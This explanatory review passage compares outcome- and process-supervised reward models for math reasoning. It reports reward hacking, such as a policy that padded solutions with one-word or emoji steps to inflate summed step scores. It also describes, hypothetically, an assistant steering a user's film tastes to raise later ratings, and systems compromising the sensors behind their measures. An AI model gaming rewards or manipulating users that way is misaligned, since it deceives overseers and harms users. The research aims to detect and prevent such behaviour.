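Each reward model is a copy of the language model, finetuned to read a problem and a solution and predict the word "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. The ORM and the PRM differ only in what that word means. For the ORM, a program compares the final answer with the answer key and labels every step "correct" if they match and "incorrect" if they don't. For the PRM, a human rater marks the first major mistake. Every step before it gets the label "correct", and that step and all later ones get "incorrect".

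A problem in the paper's appendix shows the difference. A bird flies south for 10 hours at 30 miles per hour, north for 2 hours at 18, then south for 5 hours at 22. The distance between its two homes is 300 − 36 + 110 = 374 miles, but one of DeepMind's models added the northward miles instead of subtracting them. The labels below follow the study's rules, but the estimates in the last column are invented.

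| Step | Expert label | Answer label | Estimated chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 30 = 300 miles south | Correct | Incorrect | 0.6 |
| 2 × 18 = 36 miles north | Correct | Incorrect | 0.6 |
| 5 × 22 = 110 miles south | Correct | Incorrect | 0.7 |
| 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 miles apart | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0.2 |
| Final answer: 446 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0.1 |

After step t, the two models therefore estimate different probabilities:

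ORM: P(final answer correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

PRM: P(steps 1 to t all correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

Each of DeepMind's expert labels covers all the steps so far, so the PRM's last prediction covers the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained their PRM to score each step separately, then multiplied the probabilities to score the solution.

The ORM learned from about 440 times as many solutions as the PRM (calculated from the paper's figures), because it used 96 samples per training problem. Its labels required no human effort beyond the answer key. The PRM learned from 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels, drawn from 530 problems on which the SFT model's majority answer was wrong.

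Because this set was so small, the researchers started the PRM from the ORM and fine-tuned it at one-twentieth of the SFT learning rate. The PRM is therefore an outcome-trained model adjusted with expert labels. The ORM in the SFT-based systems isn't trained purely on outcomes, because it started from the SFT model.

### Agreement with the experts

The researchers tested both reward models on another 162 solutions, containing 913 steps, whose labels they had checked by hand. The ORM's predictions matched the expert labels on 85% of the steps and the answer labels on 77%.

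Part of this result would appear even if the ORM had learned only to forecast the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first three steps of the bird solution, all of them sound, can't know that the fourth will go wrong. Knowing that the model usually succeeds from such a position, the forecaster will predict success. With the invented estimates above and a threshold of 0.5, the forecaster matches the expert labels on all five steps and the answer labels on two. The answer labels are harder to match at the early steps because they depend on what happens later in the solution.

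For this reason the researchers repeated the comparison on the last step only, when the solution is complete and there are no later steps to predict. There, the two labels differ only when the answer is right but an earlier step is wrong. Uesato and colleagues report similar results, with slightly higher agreement everywhere. The ORM still agreed more with the expert labels than with the outcome labels, so it tended to reject solutions like the face-mask one, which its training labels marked as correct.

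The last-step check is less conclusive than it looks. It covers only 162 solutions, and few will combine a right answer with a wrong step. A reward model that gave every solution a low score would also pass the check, because the two labels differ only on solutions that the experts reject. Such a model would have been right quite often, since the SFT model tended to get both the training and validation problems wrong.

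Reranking cut the SFT model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which is better evidence. When the ORM ranks solutions that share a final answer, the answer can't affect the order. Neither can a general tendency to give low scores, because lowering every score equally leaves the order unchanged. The ORM's scores must therefore depend on something in the working that raters also notice, either the truth of the steps or how clearly they are written.

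Uesato and colleagues suspect that the ORM learned to recognise good steps because this is easier than solving the problem itself. To reject the wrong answer, 446, without using the written steps, a network would have to calculate the correct answer, 374, internally. It is simpler to detect that step 4 adds a distance flown in the wrong direction.

They also warn that the finding may not hold in other domains. It depends on how much the written steps help the model judge whether an answer is right, and on how rarely wrong steps lead to right answers. On a yes-or-no question, a bad argument leads to the right answer about half the time, so training a reward model on answers would do much less to make it penalise bad arguments.

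### Automatic step labels and declined questions

A PRM can be trained without human labels if a program labels the steps. The DeepMind researchers tried this with a method from Li and colleagues, whose weighted vote they had also adopted. The method labels steps by matching the text of their intermediate numerical results. With these labels, the final-answer error was 15.9%, compared with 14.1% for the PRM trained on expert labels and 14.8% for the ORM. That is about 24 more wrong answers than with the expert-labeled PRM and 15 more than with the ORM, too few to rank the methods firmly. Matching numbers would also miss errors in wording when the arithmetic is correct, as in the sentence about "2 days in a day".

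Expert labels also made little difference when the researchers let the SFT model decline the 30% of questions with the lowest scores. The fivefold fall in error described earlier was roughly the same with either reward model.

Declining questions also withholds correct answers. Based on the published rates, the SFT model with PRM reranking got about 186 of the 1,319 test problems wrong. Declining 30% removed about 396 answers, of which about 161 were wrong and 235 right. A tutor built this way would withhold about seven of every eight wrong answers, but also about a fifth of its correct ones. Declining half of all questions instead of 30% lowered the error rate from 2.7% to 1.5%, but removed about 264 more answers, of which only about 15 were wrong.

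### Forecasts that are too pessimistic

Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues ran the most direct later test of DeepMind's finding in *GLoRe* (2024). They wanted a reward model that could show a language model where to start correcting its work. They trained ORMs from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on SVAMP, an easier set where most problems need at most three key steps. To label a step, they sampled eight continuations from it and called the step correct if any reached the right answer. They also trained a second reward model, the stepwise ORM, directly on these labels. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, where guessing would score about 50%.

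| Reward model and task | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORM, judging steps | 74 | 73 | 77 | 85 |
| ORM, judging final answers | 82 | 85 | 75 | 82 |
| Stepwise ORM, judging steps | 79 | 81 | 78 | 87 |

On SVAMP, the ORMs that Havrilla and colleagues tested were slightly better at judging steps than final answers, and DeepMind found the same order. On GSM8K, they were clearly worse at judging steps. The comparison with DeepMind is loose because Havrilla and colleagues labelled steps by sampling instead of asking people.

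Their explanation is that an ORM forecasts whether one particular model will succeed. If that model nearly always fails at division, the ORM will give low scores to a division problem before the first step and to every sound step that follows. A stronger model is less likely to fail after sound steps, so forecasts of its success are closer to judgements of those steps. This fits the SVAMP results, where the 13-billion-parameter model solved about 70% of problems and its ORM judged steps best. It may also explain the higher agreement DeepMind found on GSM8K, where its 70-billion-parameter SFT model solved 59% of the test problems with a single greedy solution, compared with 53% for the larger Llama model after expert iteration.

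One remedy is to use changes in the forecast instead of its level. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that an optimally trained outcome-supervised model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, then uses the relative change in that estimate to find the first error. In the bird example, the estimate drops from 0.7 to 0.2 at step 4, a 71% fall that identifies the mistake. On a hard division problem, the estimate might stay near 0.2 throughout, so a threshold of 0.5 would mark every step as wrong, while a method based on changes would mark none.

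### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba found that labels from sampled continuations did better than human labels on GSM8K but much worse on Olympiad problems. They distinguish a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will later succeed. Labels that depend on later success train a value model, even if its developers call it a PRM.

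The two parts of their test score show how this goes wrong. The first is the share of faulty solutions in which a reward model finds the earliest mistake, and the second is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Mistakes found, automatic labels | Mistakes found, human labels | Sound solutions passed, automatic labels | Sound solutions passed, human labels |
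|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3 | 53.1 | 91.2 | 95.3 |
| MATH | 35.2 | 48.0 | 71.9 | 90.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 87.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.1 | 29.8 | 54.4 | 86.3 |

On OlympiadBench, the model trained on automatic labels marked more than half of the correct solutions as containing errors. Havrilla and colleagues saw the same bias toward finding errors on a smaller scale. The model also located the first error in only about one in eight incorrect solutions.

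The two training sets contained different solutions, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the 860,000 solutions and replacing the automatic labels with step judgements by a 72-billion-parameter language model. The combined score rose from 19.4 to 39.4 out of 100 on OlympiadBench but fell from 74.0 to 60.9 on GSM8K. Answer-based labels thus substitute well for step judgements on grade-school problems but poorly on Olympiad problems, which supports DeepMind's warning even within mathematics.

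A reward model can be poor at judging steps and still be useful for choosing answers. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to pick one of eight solutions on seven sets of problems, the model trained on automatic labels averaged 65.9% correct and the one trained on human labels 64.9%, although the second was better at finding mistakes. Majority voting got 66.2%. They also found that many existing process reward models often give their lowest score to the final-answer step, a sign that these models mostly judge the outcome. Success at choosing answers is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge steps. DeepMind's evidence is stronger because raters read the chosen solutions.

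### Step scores without step labels

Some researchers have tried to extract step scores deliberately from answer labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained a language model so that the reward for a whole solution y is

r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises this ratio for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step, and each term can serve as that step's score.

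Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after step t, which they call q, equals

q_t = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ],

where the average E is over the ways in which the reference model might continue the solution from that point. This is a forecast again. With a very large β it becomes the average reward of the continuations, and with a very small β it becomes the reward of the best one. A step's score is the change in q that the step causes, as in AutoPSV.

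With eight solutions to each of about 33,000 problems, this method chose better answers on the MATH dataset than a reward model trained on labels from sampled continuations, which took about 39 times as much computing to develop. Adding step labels brought no improvement. This is weaker support for DeepMind's finding than it may seem, because the step labels also came from sampling continuations and checking final answers, so they added little information to the answer labels. The test also measured only how often the chosen answer was right, which Zhang and colleagues' results show can be a poor guide to how well a model judges steps.

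In *FreePRM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their reward model on mistakes that human experts had located. They trained it on step labels guessed from final answers, and used a technique they call buffer probability to limit the harm from wrong guesses. Their model averaged 53.0 out of 100 on the four datasets of Zheng and colleagues. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model trained on human labels averaged 56.5, and the one trained on 860,000 automatically labelled solutions averaged 40.1. The base models and training data may explain some of these differences, but the *FreePRM* score suggests that final answers contain more information about which steps are correct than simpler methods recover.

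Models other than reward models may also learn to judge steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes work on a method called Self-PRM, which found that language models trained with reinforcement learning can develop this ability internally.

### What theory adds

Theorists have asked whether learning from outcomes must take more data than learning from steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a learner that sees a fixed collection of attempts with only the total reward for each. It can look for a set of step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, and then train on those as if somebody had supplied them. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most about

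H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n ),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C measures how well the collected attempts cover the situations that the new policy will meet. The extra cost of seeing only totals therefore grows as a power of the number of steps and not exponentially.

The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If two routes lead to the same position in a game and the estimated rewards along them are wrong, the error will usually show up in the totals. This check doesn't work for written solutions when the "situation" is all the text so far, because two solutions share a situation only if every earlier word is identical. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that C is then a ratio between the probabilities of entire texts and can grow exponentially with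 their length.

Their model also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails for faults like the one in the face-mask solution, which no amount of data on answers would reveal. The theorem is about reaching good outcomes from outcome data, so it supports the finding on final-answer error more than the finding on steps.

They also prove that replacing the true step reward with the advantage, which is the change in expected reward caused by a step, doesn't change which policy is best. Using the level of the forecast as the reward can lead to a worse policy, which is a theoretical reason to train on changes in the forecast instead.

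The equivalence can fail when the learner has to gather its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem in which a learner that sees a reward for each step needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to d², where d is the number of parameters in the reward. A learner that sees only the outcome needs a number that grows exponentially with d. They also give an efficient outcome-based algorithm for a broad class of other problems, so whether outcome feedback is much less efficient depends on the task.

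### Beyond mathematics

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared ORMs and PRMs on mathematics and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects including law, health and history. In mathematics, where human step labels were available, the PRM chose better answers than the ORM when both scored solutions directly. On MMLU-Pro, the two were about equal. The best method overall was an ORM that wrote a critique before giving its verdict.

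The researchers give two reasons why PRMs lost their advantage. First, a language model had supplied the step labels for MMLU-Pro, and the direct-scoring PRM was very sensitive to errors when the researchers deliberately corrupted human labels in mathematics. Second, PRMs did worse on longer solutions. A PRM that scores a solution by its weakest step is more likely to wrongly reject a sound solution when it has more steps.

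Lee and colleagues also used Zheng and colleagues' human labels to examine solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. ORMs were much better than PRMs at predicting that these answers were right. In DeepMind's last-step check, by contrast, the ORM tended to reject such solutions. Many of the newer solutions came from harder problems, where a right answer often follows a wrong step, so an ORM trained on similar problems is less likely to learn that any mistake means a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues describe these cases as recoveries from error and count the ORMs' verdicts as successes. Some of those verdicts would be failures for a pupil who reads the working, because the labels don't distinguish mistakes that were corrected from mistakes that happened to lead to the right answer.

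The ORMs' scores still depended on the earlier steps. When the researchers kept the final step and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further for the 7-billion-parameter models than for the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. They ran this test only on mathematics because MMLU-Pro has no human step labels. It is therefore unknown whether the scores of an ORM trained on legal or medical answers would match a lawyer's or doctor's judgment of the reasoning.

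## Training against a reward model instead of the answer key

Uesato and colleagues also used the ORM and the PRM, instead of the answer key, to select the solutions that the policy learned from in expert iteration. The resulting systems had the lowest final-answer errors in the study.

### What each rule keeps

In ORM-RL, the policy writes 96 full solutions to a training problem and then trains on the one that the ORM scores highest. In PRM-RL, the policy writes 96 candidates for the first step, the PRM picks one, and the policy then writes 96 candidates for the next step. This continues until a step gives the final answer or the solution reaches 15 steps. A five-step solution takes 480 candidate steps (5 × 96), about as much text as 96 full solutions of that length.

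Neither rule uses the answer key to select a solution. The ORM was trained with the key earlier, but if it gives its highest score to a solution with a wrong answer, the policy trains on that solution. Final-Answer RL never trains the policy on a wrong answer, and it skips a problem when all 96 solutions have wrong answers.

As an invented example, suppose that 40 of the 96 solutions to a problem reach the right answer, but 8 of those 40 include a faulty step.

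| Method | What it keeps | Faulty solutions among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Final-Answer RL from the few-shot model | All 40 right answers | 8 of 40 |
| Final-Answer RL from the SFT model | One of the 40, at random | 1 chance in 5 |
| ORM-RL | The top-scoring solution of all 96 | Depends on the ORM |

Training on an estimate of correctness could work better than training on correctness itself, because the estimate can differ between solutions that reach the same answer. The answer key gives all 40 solutions the same reward, so it doesn't favor the 32 sound ones. The ORM gives each solution a probability, and if faulty steps lower it, the top choice will rarely be one of the 8 unsound ones. Uesato and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for their results, since the ORM's predictions had matched the expert labels on 85% of steps.

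### Lower error on both measures

The table compares the systems after reranking, which used the PRM for PRM-RL and the ORM for the others.

| System | Final-answer error | Trace error, both raters | Trace error, average | Trace error, either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + Final-Answer RL | 16.6% | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | 13.8% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| SFT + Final-Answer RL | 14.2% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 6.9% |
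| SFT + ORM-RL | 12.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| SFT + PRM-RL | 12.9% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 7.1% |

Starting from the few-shot model, ORM-RL had less than half the trace error of Final-Answer RL and answered about 37 more test problems correctly (a calculated figure). The ORM-RL system's only human input was the answer key and five worked solutions, yet its trace error of 5.5% was close to the 4.4% of the SFT model with ORM reranking.

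The paper's abstract reports a fall in reasoning error from 14.0%, the best earlier result, to 3.4%. SFT with ORM-RL achieved the 3.4% without expert step labels, combining imitation of written solutions with a reward model trained on final answers. PRM-RL, which did use step labels, reached 3.8%, a difference of less than one solution in 200.

Some of the improvement in final answers came from the policy, not from reranking. With greedy decoding, where no reward model chooses the answer, ORM-RL's error rate was about five percentage points lower than Final-Answer RL's when training started from the few-shot model, and about four points lower when it started from the SFT model. Both gaps are at least two standard errors, calculated from the paper's figures. PRM-RL's advantage over Final-Answer RL with greedy decoding was only 0.6 points, or about eight problems.

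### The score or the number of samples

The explanation that ORM-RL selects for sound reasoning is harder to establish because, in the few-shot comparison, the researchers changed both how many solutions they kept and how they chose them. Final-Answer RL kept every solution with a correct final answer, perhaps 150,000 in the first round by the earlier estimate, while ORM-RL kept one per problem, or 7,118.

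This also changes the mix of problems that the policy learns from, because keeping every right answer gives easy problems more weight than keeping one solution per problem does. The change could have raised or lowered trace error. Ding and colleagues found flawed solutions most common on problems that a model rarely solves, so the extra weight on hard problems may have increased ORM-RL's trace error. But the smaller training set may also have given the policy fewer examples of bad reasoning to copy. A run from the few-shot model that kept one right answer per problem at random would have separated the effects of the two changes, but the study did not include one.

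The SFT comparison is cleaner because both methods keep one solution per problem. Trace error fell only from 3.7% to 3.4%, or about half a solution in 200. The calculated 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about two. However, this is a weak test because written solutions and reranking had already removed most of the errors that raters could find, which left ORM-RL little to improve.

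The raters' disagreements also weaken the few-shot result. If we count only the mistakes that both raters marked, trace error was 2.1% with Final-Answer RL and 2.6% with ORM-RL, or about four and five solutions in 200. The whole improvement came from solutions that only one rater faulted, which fell from about 41 in 200 to about 12 (calculated from the published ranges). ORM-RL may have made the steps clearer, so that fewer readers objected to them, but the study offers no evidence that it reduced the mistakes both raters marked.

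Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error for the three reward-model-trained systems only after reranking. Each few-shot system had its own ORM, trained on samples from its policy, so a better reranker could account for part of the fall in trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. To measure how much the policy's own reasoning had improved, raters would have had to read solutions chosen by majority vote.

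### Choosing steps and retraining the reward model

PRM-RL did no better than ORM-RL, even though its reward model was trained on expert labels. One reason may be that PRM-RL produces its training examples by choosing the best candidate at every step. At test time, this search method had raised final-answer error by about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM, often because all the candidates repeated the same mistake. Full solutions are more varied because differences in their earlier steps lead to different continuations. The researchers suggest showing the policy the steps that the reward model has rejected, but they did not try it.

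An ORM learns from one policy's solutions, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy changes. Retraining it after each round should help, but in preliminary experiments with SFT and ORM-RL it made no significant difference, so the researchers kept one fixed ORM. When they started from the few-shot model, they retrained the ORM every round, partly to avoid imitating the many faulty steps in early solutions. Retraining takes a lot of compute, because the ORM needed roughly 20 times as many training steps as SFT. The researchers warn that they checked their preliminary results much less carefully than the main ones.

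### Reward over-optimisation

A fixed reward model can become a problem when training relies on it for longer. Its score for a solution y can be written as

r(y) = q(y) + e(y),

where q(y) is the solution's real quality and e(y) is the reward model's error. Choosing the highest score favours good solutions, but it also favours solutions that the reward model overrates. If training repeats this choice many times, the policy can learn to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the policy finds a particular trick.

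DeepMind's results show no sign of it. The policies trained against reward models improved when checked independently against the answer key. But they were trained for only five rounds, and each round of the SFT-based training started again from the SFT model, which limited how far the policy could drift.

Later researchers mostly used continual reinforcement learning, where the score for each attempt directly determines how the policy is updated. This requires a rule for combining the step scores into one reward. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of rule could decide whether training helped. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, using the average, product, maximum or minimum of the step scores as the reward.

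The maximum worked best on GSM8K, raising accuracy by 33% relative to the starting model, while the average and the minimum lowered it. On MATH, every version of the PRM reduced accuracy, while a reward model that scored whole solutions raised it by about 17%. These are relative changes in a weak model. When Pan and colleagues trained on only one of the datasets, accuracy on either was at most 2.6%. The maximum's success is also strange, since a solution with one good step and several bad ones can earn a high reward. Pan and colleagues measured only final answers, so the gain on GSM8K may not reflect better reasoning.

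Pan and colleagues also use "outcome" differently from DeepMind. They used human step labels to train their "ORM" to predict whether a solution contained a wrong step. In DeepMind's terms, both of their reward models were process-based. They differed in whether the feedback came once per solution or once per step.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* how a policy can exploit step scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH with PPO, using a reward for a correct answer plus the sum of the solution's PRM scores. Because sound steps earn positive scores, a longer solution can earn more. Hypothetically, if every step scores 0.95, a 5-step solution earns 4.75 from the PRM and a 50-step solution earns 47.5, even if the extra 45 steps contribute nothing.

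The policy learned to write short steps that scored highly. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, its steps included "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps were a single word or an emoji. The total reward reached 146.42, but the trained model was less accurate than one that had learned from correct answers alone.

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies:

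- **Clip** subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7, so padding no longer pays.
- **Delta** rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. In the sum, most of the scores cancel out, so the total stays bounded however many steps the policy writes.

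*Stop Summation* (2025) likewise identifies summing step rewards as the main cause of this kind of hacking, and proposes using the minimum instead. DeepMind's PRM-RL never summed step scores and stopped at 15 steps, so extra steps could not earn a larger total.

Rewarding steps can encourage long solutions even without a learned reward model. Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions with more than 1.5 times the reference number of steps. Their model trained only on step rewards still deviated from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the model trained on answers.

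Gao and colleagues also added an ORM's score to the reward for a correct answer, which barely changed accuracy. They suspect that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the trainer can check correctness directly. This conflicts with DeepMind's finding that ORM-RL beat Final-Answer RL. However, Gao and colleagues used the ORM's score as a bonus on every solution, while DeepMind used it to choose one solution out of 96 and trained a model nearly 50 times larger. Gao and colleagues also tracked only accuracy and length in this comparison, not faulty steps, so they would have missed an improvement in reasoning alone.

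### Why DeepSeek avoided learned process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* cites the DeepMind study in its account of approaches that failed. It argues that steps are hard to define and judge, and that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy then takes more computation and complicates the system. DeepSeek's researchers still found PRMs good at reranking finished solutions and guiding a search. They concluded that the benefits during large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. They give no figures for this comparison, and they add that their failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

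The number of training rounds helps explain why DeepMind and DeepSeek reached different conclusions. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million solutions, not many more than the 3.4 million in a five-round DeepMind run. But DeepSeek generated them in about 650 successive batches and updated the policy after each one. These figures are calculated from the published settings. A reward model used in DeepSeek's run would have had to score solutions from a policy that changed hundreds of times.

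DeepSeek did use learned reward models for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing. It included their preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

### Step scores beside an answer check

More recent methods base the reward on the answer check and give the PRM a smaller role. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PROF, short for process consistency filter. The policy generates more solutions than training requires, for example 16, and a program separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among the solutions with right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among the rest, it keeps either a random selection or those with low step scores, and it balances the number of right and wrong answers as far as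 possible. The policy then trains on the solutions PROF kept, with rewards that depend only on their final answers.

Ye and colleagues compared this with answer rewards alone and with "blending", which adds the average step score to the answer reward. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of math problems.

| Base model | Answers only | Blended reward | PROF, wrong answers filtered at random | PROF, both groups filtered by step scores |
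|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending did worst with every model. The solutions grew longer and more repetitive even though this reward averaged the step scores instead of summing them, so averaging does not prevent over-optimisation either. PROF did better than answer rewards alone in five of its six results. The exception was with Llama, when the PRM, trained on solutions from Qwen models, also filtered the wrong answers.

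PROF also improved the reasoning behind right answers. Before training, a Claude model classified 26.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's right-answer solutions as flawed. Removing the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, while removing a random half would have removed about 50%. That would lower the flawed share to about 18% (calculated from these figures). After reinforcement learning, the flawed share on test problems was 8% with answer rewards alone and 6% with PROF. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's verdicts cannot replace careful human judgement. For problems that both trained models had solved, they also sampled eight continuations from each step. Continuations from the PROF model's steps reached the right answer more often, by 9% to 37% depending on the set of problems.

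PROF needs some right answers to choose from. *VeriGate* deals with the opposite case, when every attempt at a problem is wrong and GRPO has nothing to learn from. This happened on 45.6% of MATH training problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training. On those problems only, *VeriGate* switches to PRM scores. Each step j receives credit for itself and everything after it,

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S,

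where r is the PRM's score for a step and S is the number of steps. The method then compares this credit with the average across all steps of all attempts at the problem. As soon as one attempt succeeds and another fails, the answer check takes over again.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 31.2% accuracy on GSM8K when the product of the PRM's step scores replaced the answer check, compared with 71.1% with answer rewards and 72.1% with *VeriGate*. Compared with answer rewards alone, *VeriGate* raised average accuracy across all six test sets from 24.8% to 27.8% for this model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model (averages calculated from the published results).

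Scores from a second reward model gave direct evidence of over-optimisation. On a set of hard problems, the policy trained on PRM scores alone received an average score of 0.51 from the PRM it was trained against but only 0.03 from an independent one. The *VeriGate* policy received 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly, so the higher score did not reflect more correct answers.

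*VeriGate* includes a proof that some kinds of reward hacking cannot affect its training. If a change in style raises or rescales the credit for every attempt at a problem equally, comparing each attempt with the average cancels the effect. The proof does not cover a single attempt that gains credit by adding high-scoring steps. Because the method sums scores over later steps, such padding could still raise an attempt's credit on problems where the PRM is used.

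## Why the result was read as favouring process supervision for safety

Some AI safety researchers preferred feedback on steps, often called "process supervision", to feedback on final answers before anyone had compared the two on problems in ordinary language. The DeepMind study gave them a measured difference to cite. Uesato and colleagues made three safety arguments for process-based feedback: it reduces errors that an easy check would miss, it selects for reasoning people understand, and it gives a system no reward for tampering with later feedback. Their experiment tested the first claim directly and the second weakly, and did not test the third.

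### Ought's essay

Ought published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022, seven months before the study. Its authors, Stuhlmüller and Byun, thanked Uesato for discussions and for comments on a draft, so the essay and the experiment draw on some of the same ideas.

Stuhlmüller and Byun observe that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. People would trust a process-based AI system for the same reason. Its developers would break a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, and train the system on human demonstrations or judgements of each step. To find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, for example, the system might search for studies, check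 whether each one was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest.

The essay gives two main reasons for working this way. One is that many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from. Scoring a policy forecast could take thirty years, but people can judge the reasoning behind it now. Uesato and colleagues mention a more practical case, in which researchers trained a model to summarise whole books by supervising its summaries of shorter passages, because asking people to judge summaries of entire books would have cost too much.

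The other reason is that a system can game an outcome measure. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a measurable substitute, which doesn't fully separate good results from results that only look good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to eventually find it easier to compromise the sensors or institutions behind the measure than to do the job well.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also feared that outcome-based training would be hard to abandon once established. Developers can nearly always improve a score by tuning all the parts of a system together, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings a person could check. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that joint tuning had already become dominant in computer vision and language processing, where structured systems performed much worse. They thought impressive results from process-based feedback might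 change researchers' habits, but they had none to offer.

GSM8K could not test either of the main safety reasons for favouring process supervision, because every problem has a known answer and a model has no way to corrupt the answer key.

### Errors that survive an easy check

Trace error counts only reasoning mistakes in solutions with correct final answers, which checking against the answer key would miss. In the safety argument, the answer key represents any easy-to-run automatic check, and the mistakes it misses represent the errors that would reach users.

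The experiment best supports the argument that training on final answers alone can leave faulty reasoning uncorrected. The model trained against the answer key reached the right answer about as often as the model trained on written solutions, but it more often used faulty reasoning to get there.

However, the hidden errors were mostly harmless. GSM8K gave no incentive for concealment, and the solutions that raters marked contain muddled sentences and slips that cancel out. The experiment shows that training against a check can leave errors that the check misses. It gives little evidence of how serious those errors would be in a system with more opportunity to do harm. Trace error was also low for some models trained using a reward model based on final answers, so the result does not favour only human feedback on steps.

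Uesato and colleagues concluded from this that, in general, outcome-based feedback suits cases where "a reliable and complete evaluation metric is available", and process-based feedback suits the others. One of their examples is computer chip design. Engineers can measure a layout's area and power consumption, so a system can learn from those measurements without being taught how to design a good layout, whereas process-based training would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

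The GSM8K answer key is reliable, but it is incomplete for teaching a child because it can't be used to assess the explanation. Similarly, in question answering, a user can hardly rely on even a correct answer without seeing the sources that led to it.

### Reasoning that people understand

A person can reward a good step only after recognising it as good, so process-based feedback should favour steps that people understand. Outcome-based feedback doesn't require anyone to understand the steps, so if the easiest way to a high score is a strategy that nobody can follow, training will reinforce it.

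The study offers little evidence for this. Uesato and colleagues cite a rise in trace error when Final-Answer RL is added to the SFT model, but the rise could be due to chance. The disagreements between raters are more suggestive, since they could mean that the outcome-trained model's steps were harder to follow. But the researchers asked raters to find mistakes, not to say how well they understood a solution, and nobody tested whether a pupil could learn from it.

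The authors accept that this argument has a serious limit when a task is beyond most experts, because process-based feedback requires someone who already understands the task. They suggest training the people who give feedback, working with specialists, or having AI systems help. One proposal for AI help is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can more easily see which is right.

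### Tampering with feedback

In AI safety research, tampering means that a system corrupts the process that produces its feedback in order to get better feedback. The DeepMind paper gives the example of an assistant that interacts repeatedly with one user and learns from the user's total reported satisfaction. The assistant can raise that total by being helpful or by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy.

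Suppose the assistant recommends films. It can suggest one that suits the user, which she rates 8, or push her towards more predictable tastes, which scores only 6 but raises each of her next ten ratings by one point. Pushing her loses 2 points now and gains 10 later, so training on the total rating favours it. With process-based feedback, she judges each suggestion on its merits, and training credits each judgement only to the suggestion it concerns. Pushing her then scores 6 instead of 8, and the later increases don't count in its favour. The assistant might still change her tastes by accident, but training would not encourage it to.

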